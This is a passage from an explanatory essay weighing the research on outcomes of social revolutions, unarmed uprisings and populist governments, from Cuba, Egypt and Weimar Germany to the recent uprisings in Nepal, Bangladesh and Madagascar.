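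Neither Russia nor China gained political freedom from its revolution. The extra schooling and longer lives make up for that only if one is willing to trade one good for the other, as some people are. A landless labourer in Henan in 1949 might have accepted a clinic in place of a vote he had never had, but nobody offered him that choice or warned him about the coming famine.

### Why there are almost no new ones

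Beissinger told Laczó that there have been practically no new attempts at social revolution since the mid-1990s, and named the uprising that began in Chiapas, in southern Mexico, in 1994 as one of the last. In *What Does Revolution Mean in the 21st Century?* (2023), he writes that the dream of social revolution seems further out of reach than at any time since it emerged in the eighteenth century.

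His explanation is that the conditions that produced these revolutions no longer exist. From the 1920s on, their strength came from peasants who had grievances against landlords and lived in places the army could hardly reach. About 13 per cent of the world's people lived in towns and cities in 1900, but more than half did by the time of the interview. The Soviet Union, which had armed and inspired many of the movements, collapsed in 1991. Other kinds of revolution have become more frequent since the Cold War, and they kill fewer people.

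Beissinger's catalogue stops in 2014, so it misses the return to power in Afghanistan in 2021 of the Taliban, an Islamist movement, after a long rural war that he compares to the Chinese one. The Taliban were trying to impose a religious order rather than redistribute land, so they don't count as a social revolution if the test is class. They do count for Levitsky and Way, who include attempts to remake a society's culture by force and list the first Taliban government, of 1996 to 2001. On that wider definition, armed social revolutions still happen, but rarely. Beissinger also thinks that revolutions could take up a deeper social agenda again as inequality grows within countries.

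## What unarmed mass uprisings leave behind

Unarmed uprisings in large cities are now the most common kind of revolution. In his interview with Laczó for RevDem, Beissinger said they make up about two-fifths of all revolutions since 1985 and three-fifths of urban revolutions. On average, they leave a country freer than it was under the old ruler. But the gains tend to shrink, and the new governments are less stable than those that armed revolutionaries set up.

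### Why crowds replaced guerrillas

Revolutionaries in a capital city are close to the ministries and the palace, but also to the soldiers who guard them. Beissinger calls this the proximity dilemma. As armies acquired better weapons, armed risings in capitals mostly failed, and from the 1920s revolutionaries moved to the countryside.

Revolts returned to the cities, but most were now unarmed. Before 1985, three-quarters of revolutionary episodes in cities were armed, and since then three-quarters have been unarmed. Cities had grown so large that organisers could fill a central square with hundreds of thousands of people in a few days. A ruler who ordered troops to shoot at them while foreign journalists watched risked bringing out even more people. Technology also helped. Beissinger points out that before the Nazis used loudspeakers at rallies in the 1930s, a speaker could reach only people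 within about ten metres. After the Cold War, the United States, by then the only superpower, also helped several of these uprisings.

### Why governing is harder than winning

The broad coalitions that form quickly in mass uprisings agree on little beyond removing the ruler, and a more detailed programme would drive some members away. The uprising that removed Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986 lasted four days, and Ukraine's Orange Revolution in 2004 lasted about 17. The Chinese communists, by contrast, had two decades to build a disciplined party.

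In Ukraine the coalition broke up quickly. Crowds in Kyiv forced a rerun of a rigged presidential election, which Viktor Yushchenko won. Less than eight months after taking office, he dismissed his prime minister, Yulia Tymoshenko, who had led the protests with him. Viktor Yanukovych, whose fraudulent victory had set off the protests, became prime minister in 2006 and won the presidency in 2010.

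The new government also inherits the old state. Lenin thought revolutionaries had to smash the state and build another, and doing so in Russia killed a great many people. After an unarmed uprising, most of the old judges, police officers, tax inspectors and generals go back to work. This keeps the hospitals open and makes civil war less likely, but it also leaves in place the officials whose bribe-taking helped cause the protests.

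Beissinger's averages fit this account. Political freedom and government accountability improve compared with the old regime, but in the first few years freedom is usually still below the average for electoral democracies over the past century, and it then tends to slip. Corruption stays at about the same level as before the uprising, which is also about the level in countries where a similar uprising failed, and far above the level in an average democracy.

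So the typical successor regime allows more political freedom than its predecessor and is about as corrupt. Neither result supports the idea that these revolts usually produce worse regimes. Many participants must still have been disappointed, because corruption and the economy had been their main complaints.

### Comparing new democracies with each other

An average democracy is a demanding standard for a new government, since the average includes countries that have been democracies for generations. Bethke and Pinckney (2019), in *Non-violent resistance and the quality of democracy*, made a fairer comparison among 101 transitions from autocracy to democracy between 1945 and 2006. An unarmed campaign helped start 41 of them, and an armed campaign helped start four. In the other 56 there was no resistance campaign, and people at the top led the reform.

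Countries where large crowds protest may have had better prospects for democracy anyway. To correct for this, Bethke and Pinckney matched countries with similar incomes, levels of urbanisation, histories of instability and shares of democratic neighbours, and took account of whether the old regime was military. They then measured the change in each country's score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index since the year before the transition, which removes lasting differences such as a long tradition of strong churches or trade unions.

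The raw averages illustrate this before-and-after step. A year before the transition, both groups scored about 0.32. A year after it, the countries with unarmed campaigns scored 0.65 and the others 0.51. The first group had gained 0.33 and the second 0.19, a difference of 0.14. In the matched comparisons, the advantage was between 0.14 and 0.20 in each of the first five years. According to Bethke and Pinckney, the United States and Nepal were about 0.2 apart in 2017.

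Almost all of the advantage came from freedom of expression and freedom of association, at about 0.2 each. They found no clear effect on who could vote or whether voters chose the top officials, and only an unreliable effect on how clean the elections were. They suggest that people who have organised a mass campaign get used to speaking openly and working with groups they disagree with, and expect to go on doing so. Transitions led from the top often depend on an agreement not to revisit the past. In Spain, politicians agreed after Franco's death not to pursue the crimes of his rule.

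The sample contains only countries that became democracies, so this result doesn't describe unarmed uprisings in general. It excludes any uprising that drove out one dictator but led to another. The corrections could also miss a change in political conditions that encouraged both protest and democracy, such as a ruling party losing confidence.

The new democracies also seem to last. Bayer, Bethke and Lambach (2016), in *The democratic dividend of nonviolent resistance*, found that democracies survived substantially longer if an unarmed campaign had taken place during the transition. This doesn't contradict Beissinger's finding that governments born of unarmed uprisings don't last as long as those of other revolutions, because he is comparing them with regimes like the Soviet Union, which lasted for decades without being a democracy.

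Bethke and Pinckney think the memory of a successful campaign helps people defend democracy later. In Poland in 2017, crowds protested against a plan to give the government more control over the courts, and Lech Wałęsa, the former leader of Solidarity, spoke to them. The president vetoed much of the plan but signed a revised version that December.

### When the old regime comes back

The people an uprising overthrows sometimes retake power. Clarke (2023), in *Revolutionary Violence and Counterrevolution*, made the first worldwide count of counterrevolutions, which he defined as attempts, involving former officials of the old regime, to restore a version of it by irregular means such as a coup, an invasion or a rebellion. He searched the ten years after each of the 123 successful revolutions, armed and unarmed, on Beissinger's list for 1900 to 2015. A return through elections, like Yanukovych's,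 doesn't count.

He found 98 attempts, which took place after 65 of the 123 revolutions. Twenty-two succeeded, so about 18 per cent of revolutions ended this way. In 18 of those 22 cases, fewer than 1,000 people had died in the original revolution. The list includes South Korea in 1961, Thailand in 1976 and Sudan in 1989, but none of the famous social revolutions, such as those in Russia, China and Vietnam.

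Violence in the original revolution made little difference to whether anyone attempted a counterrevolution, but a large difference to whether one succeeded. These are Clarke's estimates after controlling for other factors:

| | Revolution with very few deaths | Revolution with hundreds of thousands of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a counterrevolution succeeds, if someone attempts one | nearly 50% | about 10% |
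| Chance that a counterrevolution overturns the revolution, counting those that nobody challenged | about 20% | 8% or less |

Clarke's explanation is mostly about the army. Unarmed crowds win when soldiers stop defending the ruler, so the army survives the revolution largely intact, often with many of the same generals. If those generals turn against the new government, it has no force of its own to stop them. Rebels who win a civil war have beaten the old army and have their own. In Clarke's data, counterrevolutions overturned 5 of the 63 revolutions that gave the new government its own armed force, and 17 of the 60 that didn't.

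The sample is small, and armed and unarmed revolutions tend to happen in different kinds of countries. Clarke controlled for income, population, foreign backing and several other factors, and the result held when he removed the most influential cases. Death tolls include people the government killed, so they are an imperfect measure of how violent the revolutionaries were. But he got similar results when he instead looked at whether there was a civil war or whether the revolutionaries had an army.

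An armed revolution does not necessarily leave people better off, because an army that can stop the old generals from returning can also stop voters from removing the revolutionaries.

### Cuba in 1933 and 1959

Clarke tests his explanation on two revolutions in Cuba. In July 1933 a bus drivers' strike grew into a general strike against President Gerardo Machado, who had kept power through a sham election. Police killed 20 demonstrators and the protests spread. Machado fled on 12 August, and a revolt of junior soldiers put a sergeant, Fulgencio Batista, in charge of the army.

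The coalition split almost at once. Moderates and the United States wanted a former ambassador as president, but radical students and Batista's men forced in a professor, Ramón Grau. Grau depended on students who wanted faster change and soldiers who didn't, and he had to use the soldiers to put down a rebellion by the moderates in November. That month Antonio Guiteras, who led the students, started to build an armed force to match Batista's, but it was too late. Batista made Grau resign on 14 January 1934, after about 100 days in office.

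Fidel Castro's guerrillas overthrew Batista's dictatorship 25 years later. Castro had a few thousand fighters at most, but they were loyal to him, while Batista's much larger army was corrupt and its soldiers were deserting. Castro jailed the army's senior officers and gave many top state posts to former guerrillas.

Castro's enemies tried at least three times to bring the old regime back. In August 1959 the government captured a planeload of armed men equipped by the Dominican Republic. In April 1961 about 1,400 exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs with American backing and lost within 72 hours. A small insurgency in the Escambray mountains lasted until the mid-1960s. Clarke argues that Soviet help doesn't explain Castro's survival, because the alliance mostly took shape after the Bay of Pigs.

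The pair supports Clarke's account of why counterrevolutions succeed, although Batista is an odd example of the old regime, since he had joined the revolt against its officers. It also shows that a revolution can survive and still leave people less free, because Cuba had more political freedom in the two decades after the revolution that failed than in the two decades after the one that lasted. Cuba adopted a democratic constitution in 1940, elected Grau president in 1944, and held competitive elections until Batista seized power again in 1952. Castro never allowed a competitive election after he took over.

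### Egypt and Tunisia

Clarke published a book on the subject, *Return of Tyranny*, in 2025. Nearly one in three democratic revolutions later falls to a counterrevolution, according to *The Fragility of Democratic Revolutions*, Stanford CDDRL's summary of a seminar he gave there that November. The rate is higher than for revolutions as a whole because leftist and nationalist revolutions, which are usually armed, seldom fall this way.

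He advises new leaders to keep their supporters ready to return to the streets, because the crowd is their only power over the old army. In Venezuela, an unarmed uprising removed a military government in 1958. When officers attempted a coup later that year, the new leaders called out hundreds of thousands of people, and the officers backed down.

Egypt's leaders did the opposite. The army took charge when Hosni Mubarak resigned in February 2011, and in June 2012 Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, won a close presidential election. According to Clarke, Morsi tried to please the generals and the old elite, pushed his secular allies aside and discouraged protest. People kept protesting, but now against him, and the army removed him in July 2013 after huge demonstrations.

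That August, security forces killed more than 800 of his supporters in one day at a sit-in in Cairo. By Clarke's figures, 846 people had died in the whole uprising against Mubarak. The general who led the coup, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, became president in 2014 and later had the constitution changed so that he could stay until 2030. By most accounts his government has been more repressive than Mubarak's was in its last years, so Egypt ended up with a worse regime, on both political freedom and state killing. The army installed that regime after the revolutionaries had split.

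Tunisia's uprising began a few weeks before Egypt's and had much the same causes. But Zine Ben Ali had relied on the police and kept the army small, so there were no powerful generals waiting to take over. The Islamist party Ennahda won the first election with about two-fifths of the seats, so it had to govern with two secular parties. In 2013, after gunmen murdered two left-wing politicians, the country came close to a breakdown like Egypt's. The national trade union federation and three other organisations got the parties to negotiate, and Ennahda stepped down from government in early 2014, after the assembly had agreed a constitution.

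Tunisia doesn't fit neatly with Clarke's advice. Ennahda compromised with its opponents, including politicians from the old regime, and democracy survived for another seven years. But the trade unions could call a general strike at any point, so the threat of mass action and the willingness to compromise worked together.

The economy hardly grew over the next few years, and in 2019 voters elected Kais Saied, a populist law lecturer without a party who campaigned against the whole political class. He suspended parliament in July 2021, later dissolved it, and brought in a new constitution that gave him far more power. He won a second term in 2024 after the authorities had jailed or barred most of his serious rivals. Saied ended the democracy that the uprising had created, but this isn't a counterrevolution under Clarke's definition, because he had held no political office under Ben Ali and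 acted more than ten years after the uprising, outside Clarke's time limit. Clarke's 18 per cent therefore understates how many revolutions lost what they had gained.

### Where the recent uprisings stand

The latest wave of uprisings began in Sri Lanka in 2022 and spread through South Asia and beyond. Journalists often call them Gen Z protests, after the generation now aged roughly 13 to 28. Chenoweth and Cebul (2026), in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, describe weak economies, high youth unemployment and, above all, anger at corrupt politicians. They note that many of these movements have no leaders. This makes them harder to repress, but leaves nobody to bargain for them when the government falls.

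| Country | Who fell | Who governs in late 2026 | How and when they took office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | President Gotabaya Rajapaksa, July 2022 | President Anura Kumara Dissanayake | Won an election in September 2024 |
| Bangladesh | Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina, August 2024 | Prime Minister Tarique Rahman | His party won an election in February 2026 |
| Nepal | Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli, September 2025 | Prime Minister Balendra Shah | His party won an election in March 2026 |
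| Madagascar | President Andry Rajoelina, October 2025 | Colonel Michaël Randrianirina | The army took power in October 2025 |

It is early to judge most of these uprisings. In Clarke's list, 19 of the 22 successful counterrevolutions began within about four years of the revolution. Sri Lanka has just passed that point, Bangladesh is about halfway there, and Nepal and Madagascar are only a year in.

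Sri Lanka had the clearest economic shock. The government stopped paying its foreign debts in April 2022, and fuel, medicine and cooking gas ran short. Crowds stormed President Rajapaksa's residence in July, and he fled abroad and resigned. Parliament, where his party still had a majority, replaced him with Ranil Wickremesinghe, a veteran politician. The day after taking the oath, Wickremesinghe sent troops to clear the main protest camp. He later agreed a rescue loan with the International Monetary Fund, and voters removed him at the next election.

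Dissanayake's party had led two failed armed revolts, in 1971 and the late 1980s, but he won power at the polls. His alliance went from three seats in parliament to 159 out of 225. The constitution is the same, so by the definition used here Sri Lanka has a new government but not a new regime. The economy shrank by more than 7 per cent in 2022 and grew by about 5 per cent in 2024. Sri Lanka has had the best outcome of the four so far, though its elections were already competitive before the uprising.

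In Bangladesh, students began protesting in 2024 against a quota that reserved many government jobs for the families of independence fighters. The government killed hundreds of people, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India. An interim government under Muhammad Yunus, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, ran the country for a year and a half and banned her party, the Awami League, from political activity. The election therefore went ahead without the party that had governed since 2009, and its old rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, won. Its leader, Tarique Rahman, is the son of a former president and a former prime minister, and he had returned from 17 years in London only in December 2025. He took office in February 2026, a date the Awami League confirms in *Tarique Rahman's Incompetence* (2026), an attack on his record.

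In a referendum that month, about 68 per cent of voters also approved the July Charter, a package of reforms that would limit prime ministers to ten years in office, protect the independence of the courts and create an upper house. But IANS's *Bangladesh* (2026), a news agency report, reports that the BNP's members refused to take the oath for the council meant to write these changes into the constitution. The party says it will carry out every provision the parties agreed on, according to The Daily Star's *Opposition misleading people over July Charter* (2026). *July Charter, referendum must form basis of dialogue with government* (2026) reports that in late November the opposition was still demanding that talks with the government start from the charter and the referendum. Bangladeshis can now choose from more parties than under Hasina, though not hers, but the limits on future prime ministers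 depend on the current one's consent.

Nepal's uprising lasted two days. On 8 September 2025 security forces shot dead 19 people who were protesting against corruption and a ban on social media. The next day crowds burned down parliament and politicians' homes, and Oli resigned. Activists picked an interim prime minister on Discord, a chat platform, and she organised elections for March. The Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded in 2022, won 182 of the 275 seats, just short of two-thirds. Shah, a 35-year-old rapper and engineer who had been mayor of Kathmandu, took office as prime minister on 27 March 2026. *A generational change in Nepali politics* (Rana, 2026) reports that the police detained Oli and his former home minister on 28 March.

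The protesters removed the old leaders, but Shah's government has been impatient with the checks on its power. *Balendra Shah administration goes fast with ordinances* (The Kathmandu Post, 2026) reports that it issued 13 ordinances, which are laws made without parliament, in under eight months, although it could easily have passed ordinary laws. In November it removed the police chief, and police detained journalists. The party's chairman, Rabi Lamichhane, publicly criticised both decisions. *Who is the real prime minister?* (2026), a column in the same newspaper, notes that the party's rules give him extraordinary power over its members. The constitution is unchanged and the election was competitive, so this isn't yet a worse regime than Oli's. The unarmed uprising has given Nepal an unusually strong government, and the danger comes more from that strength than from the generals.

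In Madagascar, crowds protested against water and power cuts from late September 2025. On 12 October an army unit announced that it had taken control of the armed forces. President Rajoelina fled, and on 14 October the constitutional court gave his powers to Randrianirina, one of the unit's officers. Randrianirina promised to hand over power within 24 months, but Oeil d'Afrique's *Transition à Madagascar : Randrianirina refuse le dialogue* (2026) reports that no binding law sets that limit and that he has ruled out political talks.

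His timetable is already slipping. In August he announced a first vote for July 2027 and a presidential election before December 2027, according to Mandimbisoa R.'s *Transition de la Refondation* (2026). The plan counts the 24 months from January 2026, nearly three months after he took power. The national consultation that is supposed to come first had hardly begun by November, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026). The government now treats a constitutional referendum as the main vote of 2027, according to the Rio Times' *Madagascar May Hold Only One Vote in 2027* (2026). Chenoweth and Cebul think protesters may not resist the army if it gets the water and electricity working.

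In Madagascar, mass protests brought Marc Ravalomanana to power in 2002. In 2009 soldiers helped Rajoelina push him out, which Clarke counts as a successful counterrevolution. The unit that backed Rajoelina in 2009 turned on him in 2025.

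## What happens when populists win elections after a crisis

Voters in a democracy can throw out the whole political class without an uprising, and the winner takes over a working state. But a democracy has more freedom to lose than a dictatorship does. Ben Ali's Tunisia was already a police state in 2010, whereas Germany in 1929 had free elections, independent courts and newspapers from across the political spectrum. A populist government can therefore be much milder than an average dictatorship and still leave its country less free than before.

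### Banking crashes and far-right votes

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch 2015; journal version 2016) is the broadest study of how voters react to financial crises. It covers 827 parliamentary elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. It separates recessions that came with a banking crisis from ordinary recessions and from deep slumps without a crash, and estimates how votes changed in each of the following years.

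After a banking crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30 per cent within five years, for example from 10 per cent of the vote to about 13 per cent. The far left gained less. Deep slumps without a banking crisis had a much weaker political effect, and ordinary recessions had little or none.

*The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), a summary of the results, adds that anti-government demonstrations almost tripled and riots doubled after crashes. Since 1950, governing parties have also lost votes after crashes, and parliaments have split into more parties. Most of these effects faded within ten years. The paper suggests, without testing the idea, that voters may forgive an oil shock or a war as bad luck, but blame a crash on greed, favouritism and bad policy, and then resent paying to rescue the banks.

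Krishnarajan found that banking crises destabilised regimes less than long slumps did. This is compatible with extremist parties gaining votes after banking crises, because a party can gain votes without getting into government, let alone changing the political rules.

The far right can also surge without a crash. Alternative for Germany's share of the vote doubled from 10.4 per cent in 2021 to 20.8 per cent in February 2025, after high inflation and two years in which the economy shrank slightly. Immigration was a major issue in the 2025 campaign, so the economy may explain only part of the rise.

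### Weimar Germany

In May 1928 the Nazi party won 2.6 per cent of the vote. The American stock market crashed in 1929, and foreign lenders pulled their money out of Germany. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from 1930 to 1932, used emergency decrees to cut wages, benefits and public spending and to raise taxes while the economy was shrinking. In July 1931 Danatbank, one of Germany's largest banks, collapsed, and the government closed every bank in the country for two days. By early 1932 about six million people were registered as unemployed. The Nazis won 18.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930 and 37.3 per cent in July 1932.

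The Nazis made their first large gain in votes before the bank failures, so the failures can explain only the later growth. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr et al., 2022) compares cities whose firms depended on Danatbank with less exposed cities. Incomes fell further in the exposed cities, and the Nazi vote rose more. Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi propaganda blamed Jews for the crisis. The effect on votes was larger in cities with a long history of antisemitism. The comparison can't show how many votes the banking crisis added nationally, because the crisis hurt every German city to some extent.

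In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021), Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues studied about a thousand districts in the four elections from 1930 to 1933. Places with larger spending cuts and tax rises gave the Nazis a higher share of the vote. The worst-hit places may also have had to make the deepest cuts, which would make austerity's effect look larger than it was. To reduce this problem, they also compared neighbouring districts on either side of a state border, and the link remained.

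Unemployment affected the Nazi vote less directly than people often assume. In *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, Gary King and colleagues (2008) estimated that unemployed people turned more to the Communists. The Nazis did especially well among people whom the slump had made poorer but who were unlikely to become unemployed, such as small shopkeepers and other self-employed people. Ballots were secret, so these estimates come from area totals, and they could be wrong if, say, shopkeepers voted differently in towns with many unemployed people.

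The link between depression and extremism was weaker in many other countries. Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke examined interwar elections in 28 countries and found that the far right gained most where the slump lasted years. It also gained more in countries that had only recently become democracies, already had an extremist party, and made it easy for small parties to enter parliament. Germany met all of these conditions.

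Even then, Hitler needed more than votes to become chancellor. The Nazis lost two million votes in November 1932, when the worst of the slump was over, and fell to 33.1 per cent. But together with the Communists they still held more than half the seats, so the democratic parties couldn't form a majority. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler on 30 January 1933, after conservative politicians persuaded him that they could control Hitler. By July the Nazis were the only legal party. The slump helps explain why the Nazis had enough seats to help block a majority, but Hindenburg and his advisers could have chosen someone else.

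### Incomes under 51 populists

*Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023) is the largest study of what populists do in office. It uses 770 academic works on populism to classify 1,482 presidents and prime ministers of 60 countries from 1900 to 2020. It applies the usual definition strictly, counting leaders as populists only if attacks on elites dominated their campaign and time in office. Hitler is included, but Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher are not, because they rarely attacked elites in this way.

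"Populist Leaders and the Economy" covers 60 countries and identifies 51 populist leaders, with roughly equal numbers on the left and the right. The first was Hipólito Yrigoyen, whom Argentines elected in 1916. Populists governed 16 of the 60 countries at the end of 2018, a record.

Populists often take office after a crisis. About 38 per cent of the countries where they did so had a banking crisis in the preceding five years, compared with 20 per cent of the countries without populists. Populists account for only about one in 25 terms of office. Together, these figures imply that a banking crisis raises the chance that a new leader is a populist from about 3 per cent to about 7 per cent. Funke and his co-authors use a statistical model to estimate a much larger effect, more than 40 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the averages.

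To estimate what would have happened without the populist, they built an artificial twin for each country, as Lachapelle and colleagues did for revolutionary regimes. Here the blend contains only countries that had no populist leader:

gap in year t = Y(t) − [w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + … ]

Y is income per person in the populist's country, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the same for the other countries. The weights w can't be negative and must add up to 1. A computer chooses the weights that make the twin follow the real country as closely as possible over the 15 years before the populist took office. The weights stay fixed after that, and any gap that opens between the twin and the real country is the estimated effect of the populist.

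Suppose, for example, that the twin is 50 per cent country A, 30 per cent country B and 20 per cent country C. If their incomes after 15 years are 150, 140 and 130, the twin's income is 75 + 42 + 26 = 143. If the populist's country has an income of 129, it is about 10 per cent poorer than its twin.

On average, income per person 15 years after a populist took power was more than 10 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, though the country may still have been richer than when the populist took over. Left-wing populists accounted for more of the loss, but incomes also lagged under right-wing ones. The gap took two or three years to open, so many voters would have seen little economic damage by the next election.

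The researchers tested their method in two ways. When they pretended that a populist had taken power in a country that had none, the average gap was only a third or a quarter as large as for real populists. When they pretended that each populist had taken power five years early, no gap opened until the real date. The evidence is weaker for individual countries, because a separate test found a statistically clear change in most cases but not all.

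The 10 per cent figure comes from 28 periods of populist rule that began between 1946 and 2004, not from all 51 leaders. Sixteen of the 28 were in Latin America, and the sample leaves out Hitler, Mussolini, Viktor Orbán and Donald Trump. It includes Bolivia from 1952, where the populists came to power through the armed revolution described earlier. Only a few of the cases are from rich countries such as Japan, Italy and New Zealand.

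Several policies could explain the loss. Tariffs fell less than in the twins, and trade and foreign investment grew more slowly. After 15 years, public debt was higher by up to 10 percentage points of national income. Inflation also seemed to rise, but that estimate is less precise.

Populists didn't make incomes noticeably more equal either. Funke and his co-authors measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has it all. They used incomes after taxes and benefits to capture redistribution, and found no significant change relative to the twins. Workers' share of national income also stayed about the same for roughly a decade. The researchers warn that historical data on inequality are poor. The average may also hide opposite results, since it combines leaders who promised to tax the rich with others who cut taxes on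 business.

Cole and Schofer (2023), however, studied populist governments from 1990 to 2017 and found that these governments often made the changes they had promised. A government can keep a promise to keep out imports even if incomes then fall.

### Courts, elections and the press

Using the same method, Funke and his co-authors found that judges' power to restrain the government, the fairness of elections and the freedom of the media all declined under populists. Ten years after a populist took office, the country's V-Dem ratings on these measures were 5 to 15 points lower than its twin's on a 100-point scale. The researchers compare the drop to the difference between Norway and Colombia.

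Most populists stopped short of dictatorship. Funke and his co-authors list eight who became fully authoritarian, most of them before 1960. Elections continued in most cases, though often on unfair terms.

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Populist Harm to Democracy* (2018), by the political scientists Jordan Kyle and Yascha Mounk, compares populists with other elected leaders since 1990. Democracy declined under 23 per cent of the populists and 6 per cent of the others. Half of the populists rewrote or amended the constitution, often to weaken checks on their power or to let themselves stay in office longer.

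Kyle and Mounk counted any fall in a country's Polity score as a decline, even a one-point fall, which is small enough to be coding noise. Polity also missed real declines. Hungary's score had not fallen by 2017, seven years after Orbán returned to power.

The fourfold difference also shrinks when measured per year in office. Populists stayed for six and a half years on average and other leaders for three. There were about 3.5 declines per 100 years of populist rule and 2 per 100 years of rule by others, so the rate was less than twice as high under populists. But some populists stayed so long because they had tilted the rules in their favour, so this adjustment probably goes too far. Kyle and Mounk estimated that the yearly risk of democratic collapse, meaning a fall in a democracy's Polity score to below 6, was 13 per cent higher under populists.

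A populist's first four years in office were associated with a 14 per cent drop in the Polity democracy score, relative to the average country's, and eight years with a 29 per cent drop. A second term therefore seems to matter a great deal, since by then a leader has had time to appoint judges and election officials.

Kurt Weyland, in *Populism's Threat to Democracy*, thinks people exaggerate the danger to democracy because they remember Orbán and forget the populists who failed. In 2020 he counted six leaders who destroyed democracy among 30 populist leaders in Latin America and Europe. His later essay *Why Democracy Survives Populism* reports seven cases of authoritarian rule among 40 populist governments.

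| Count | What counts as harm | Share of populists |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle and Mounk, since 1990 | Any fall in the Polity score | 23% |
| Funke and colleagues, 1900–2020 | The leader became a dictator | 8 of 51 (16%) |
| Weyland's 2020 article | The leader destroyed democracy | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Weyland's later essay, 1985–2020 | Authoritarian rule followed | 7 of 40 (18%) |

The rate of full dictatorship or authoritarian rule is roughly one in six to one in five in all three counts. The counts aren't independent, because each includes Peru's Alberto Fujimori and Venezuela's Hugo Chávez. Partial damage to democracy was more common. Kyle and Mounk found that about a third of populist governments significantly reduced civil liberties and political rights, with similar rates on the left and right.

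### What losing a democracy costs

Where a populist does end democracy, the country may also become poorer. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2025), in *Democracy in Decline*, studied countries that went from democracy to autocracy between 1999 and 2023, whether a populist, a coup or something else caused the change. They estimated a separate equation for each country:

income = country's usual level + δ × A + shared trends + error

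A is 0 while the country is a democracy and 1 once it isn't, so δ is the effect of losing democracy. The shared trends stand for influences such as new technology or world trade, which affect many countries unequally. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt extracted these trends from countries that stayed democratic throughout, then allowed their effects to differ by country. The method therefore doesn't require the countries that lost democracy to have been growing at the same rate as the others beforehand.

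On average, income per person fell by about 1.5 per cent, and the loss reached 4 to 6 per cent after two decades. The decline came mainly from the loss of free and fair elections, and there were signs that cuts to education and social support contributed. Limits on the ruler and freedom of speech seemed to matter much less for income.

These estimates are fragile. For one standard definition of democracy, the loss ranged from 1.9 per cent to almost nothing, depending on how many shared trends the equation included. Most results for broad measures of democracy could be due to chance, although Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt stress that the losses appear more consistently for electoral democracy alone.

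If these figures and the 10 per cent loss under populists are both about right, the end of democracy can explain only a small part of that loss, especially since most populists did not end it. Tariffs, debt and weaker courts would have to account for the rest.

### Who counts, and what caused the decline

Critics can object that experts are more likely to call a leader populist if the leader did badly. Funke and his colleagues tried to avoid this by judging leaders on their campaigns and style, not their policies or results. But the books and articles they relied on were often written by people who already knew how the leaders had done in office.

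Funke's team compared their list of populist leaders with four others and agreed with 91 per cent of the judgements in one and 61 per cent in another. Agreement was lowest with lists whose criteria also included leaders' economic policies. Kyle and Mounk include Vladimir Putin but Funke's team doesn't, which matters because Russia's democracy declined so far. Funke's team still found large income losses when they used only the 40 leaders who were also on at least one other list.

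A harder objection is that a failing economy could both bring the populist to power and cause the later decline. The twins' histories partly answer this. Although the computer matched them only on income, they had banking crises as often as the populists' countries did before the takeover (about 38 per cent each) and almost the same record of debt crises. Their courts, elections and media had also followed a similar trend. So the comparison is between countries with similar recent histories, only some of which turned to a populist.

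The evidence can't rule out problems that hadn't yet shown up in the economic figures. Voters may sense that an industry is dying or that officials are stealing before the national accounts record any damage. A country might then elect a populist because its economy is about to do badly.

Chuang, Holian and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on "Populist Leaders and the Economy"*, checked the study's simpler regressions, which compare growth after a populist takes office with growth in other years. They reproduced the original results, and small changes in how they dated the populists' terms made little difference. But when they added the years from 1915 to 1945, the estimated loss in annual growth over the first five years fell from about 1 percentage point to 0.4, and neither that estimate nor the 15-year one was statistically significant. They didn't retest the comparisons with twins, which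 provide the main evidence.

The added years include the 1930s, when rearmament produced rapid growth in Hitler's Germany, so income is a poor measure of how bad that regime was.

### Populists who lost

Many populists leave office without breaking the democratic system. Of 47 who took power between 1990 and 2014, eight lost a free and fair election and stepped down, and another eight left at the end of their term limits. Eleven resigned under pressure or faced impeachment, and 14 were still in power in late 2018. Greece's Alexis Tsipras, who came to power during a debt crisis in 2015, lost an election four years later and handed over power normally.

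Weyland argues that two things must coincide before a populist can destroy a democracy. The country must have weak institutions, and the leader must win overwhelming support by solving a severe crisis or spending a windfall. He found three combinations that led to the end of democracy:

- an oil or gas boom in a country that had often forced presidents out early (Venezuela, Bolivia and Ecuador)
- an economic crisis together with a large insurgency, under a president who could override the constitution (Peru)
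- an economic crisis in a country where a parliamentary majority could easily change the rules (Hungary and Turkey)

In this account, a crisis helps a populist most if the populist can end it. Fujimori ended hyperinflation and defeated the Shining Path guerrillas, and his approval rating was above 80 per cent when he closed Peru's congress. Fernando Collor was elected president of Brazil during hyperinflation but couldn't stop it, and congress impeached him.

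Weyland's theory fits all 30 cases, but he worked out the combinations after he knew the outcomes, and one combination is based on Peru alone. Some of his coding is also debatable. He records no economic crisis for Greece under Tsipras, presumably because growth had resumed by the time Tsipras took office, but the country had lost about a quarter of its output by 2013. If he had recorded a crisis, the third combination would have wrongly predicted that Greek democracy fell.

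Some populists also gave power to people whom earlier governments had ignored. Evo Morales, Bolivia's first Indigenous president, took office in 2006. A new constitution recognised 36 Indigenous peoples, and the share of Bolivians in poverty fell from about 60 per cent to under 40 per cent by 2019. Funke et al. name him as one of the few populists with lasting growth. Morales ran for a fourth term even though voters had refused to allow it in a referendum, and he resigned in 2019 after a disputed election and pressure from the army. Many Bolivians gained income and influence under him, but the limits on the president weakened, so whether his regime was worse than earlier ones depends on the measure, as it did in Iran.

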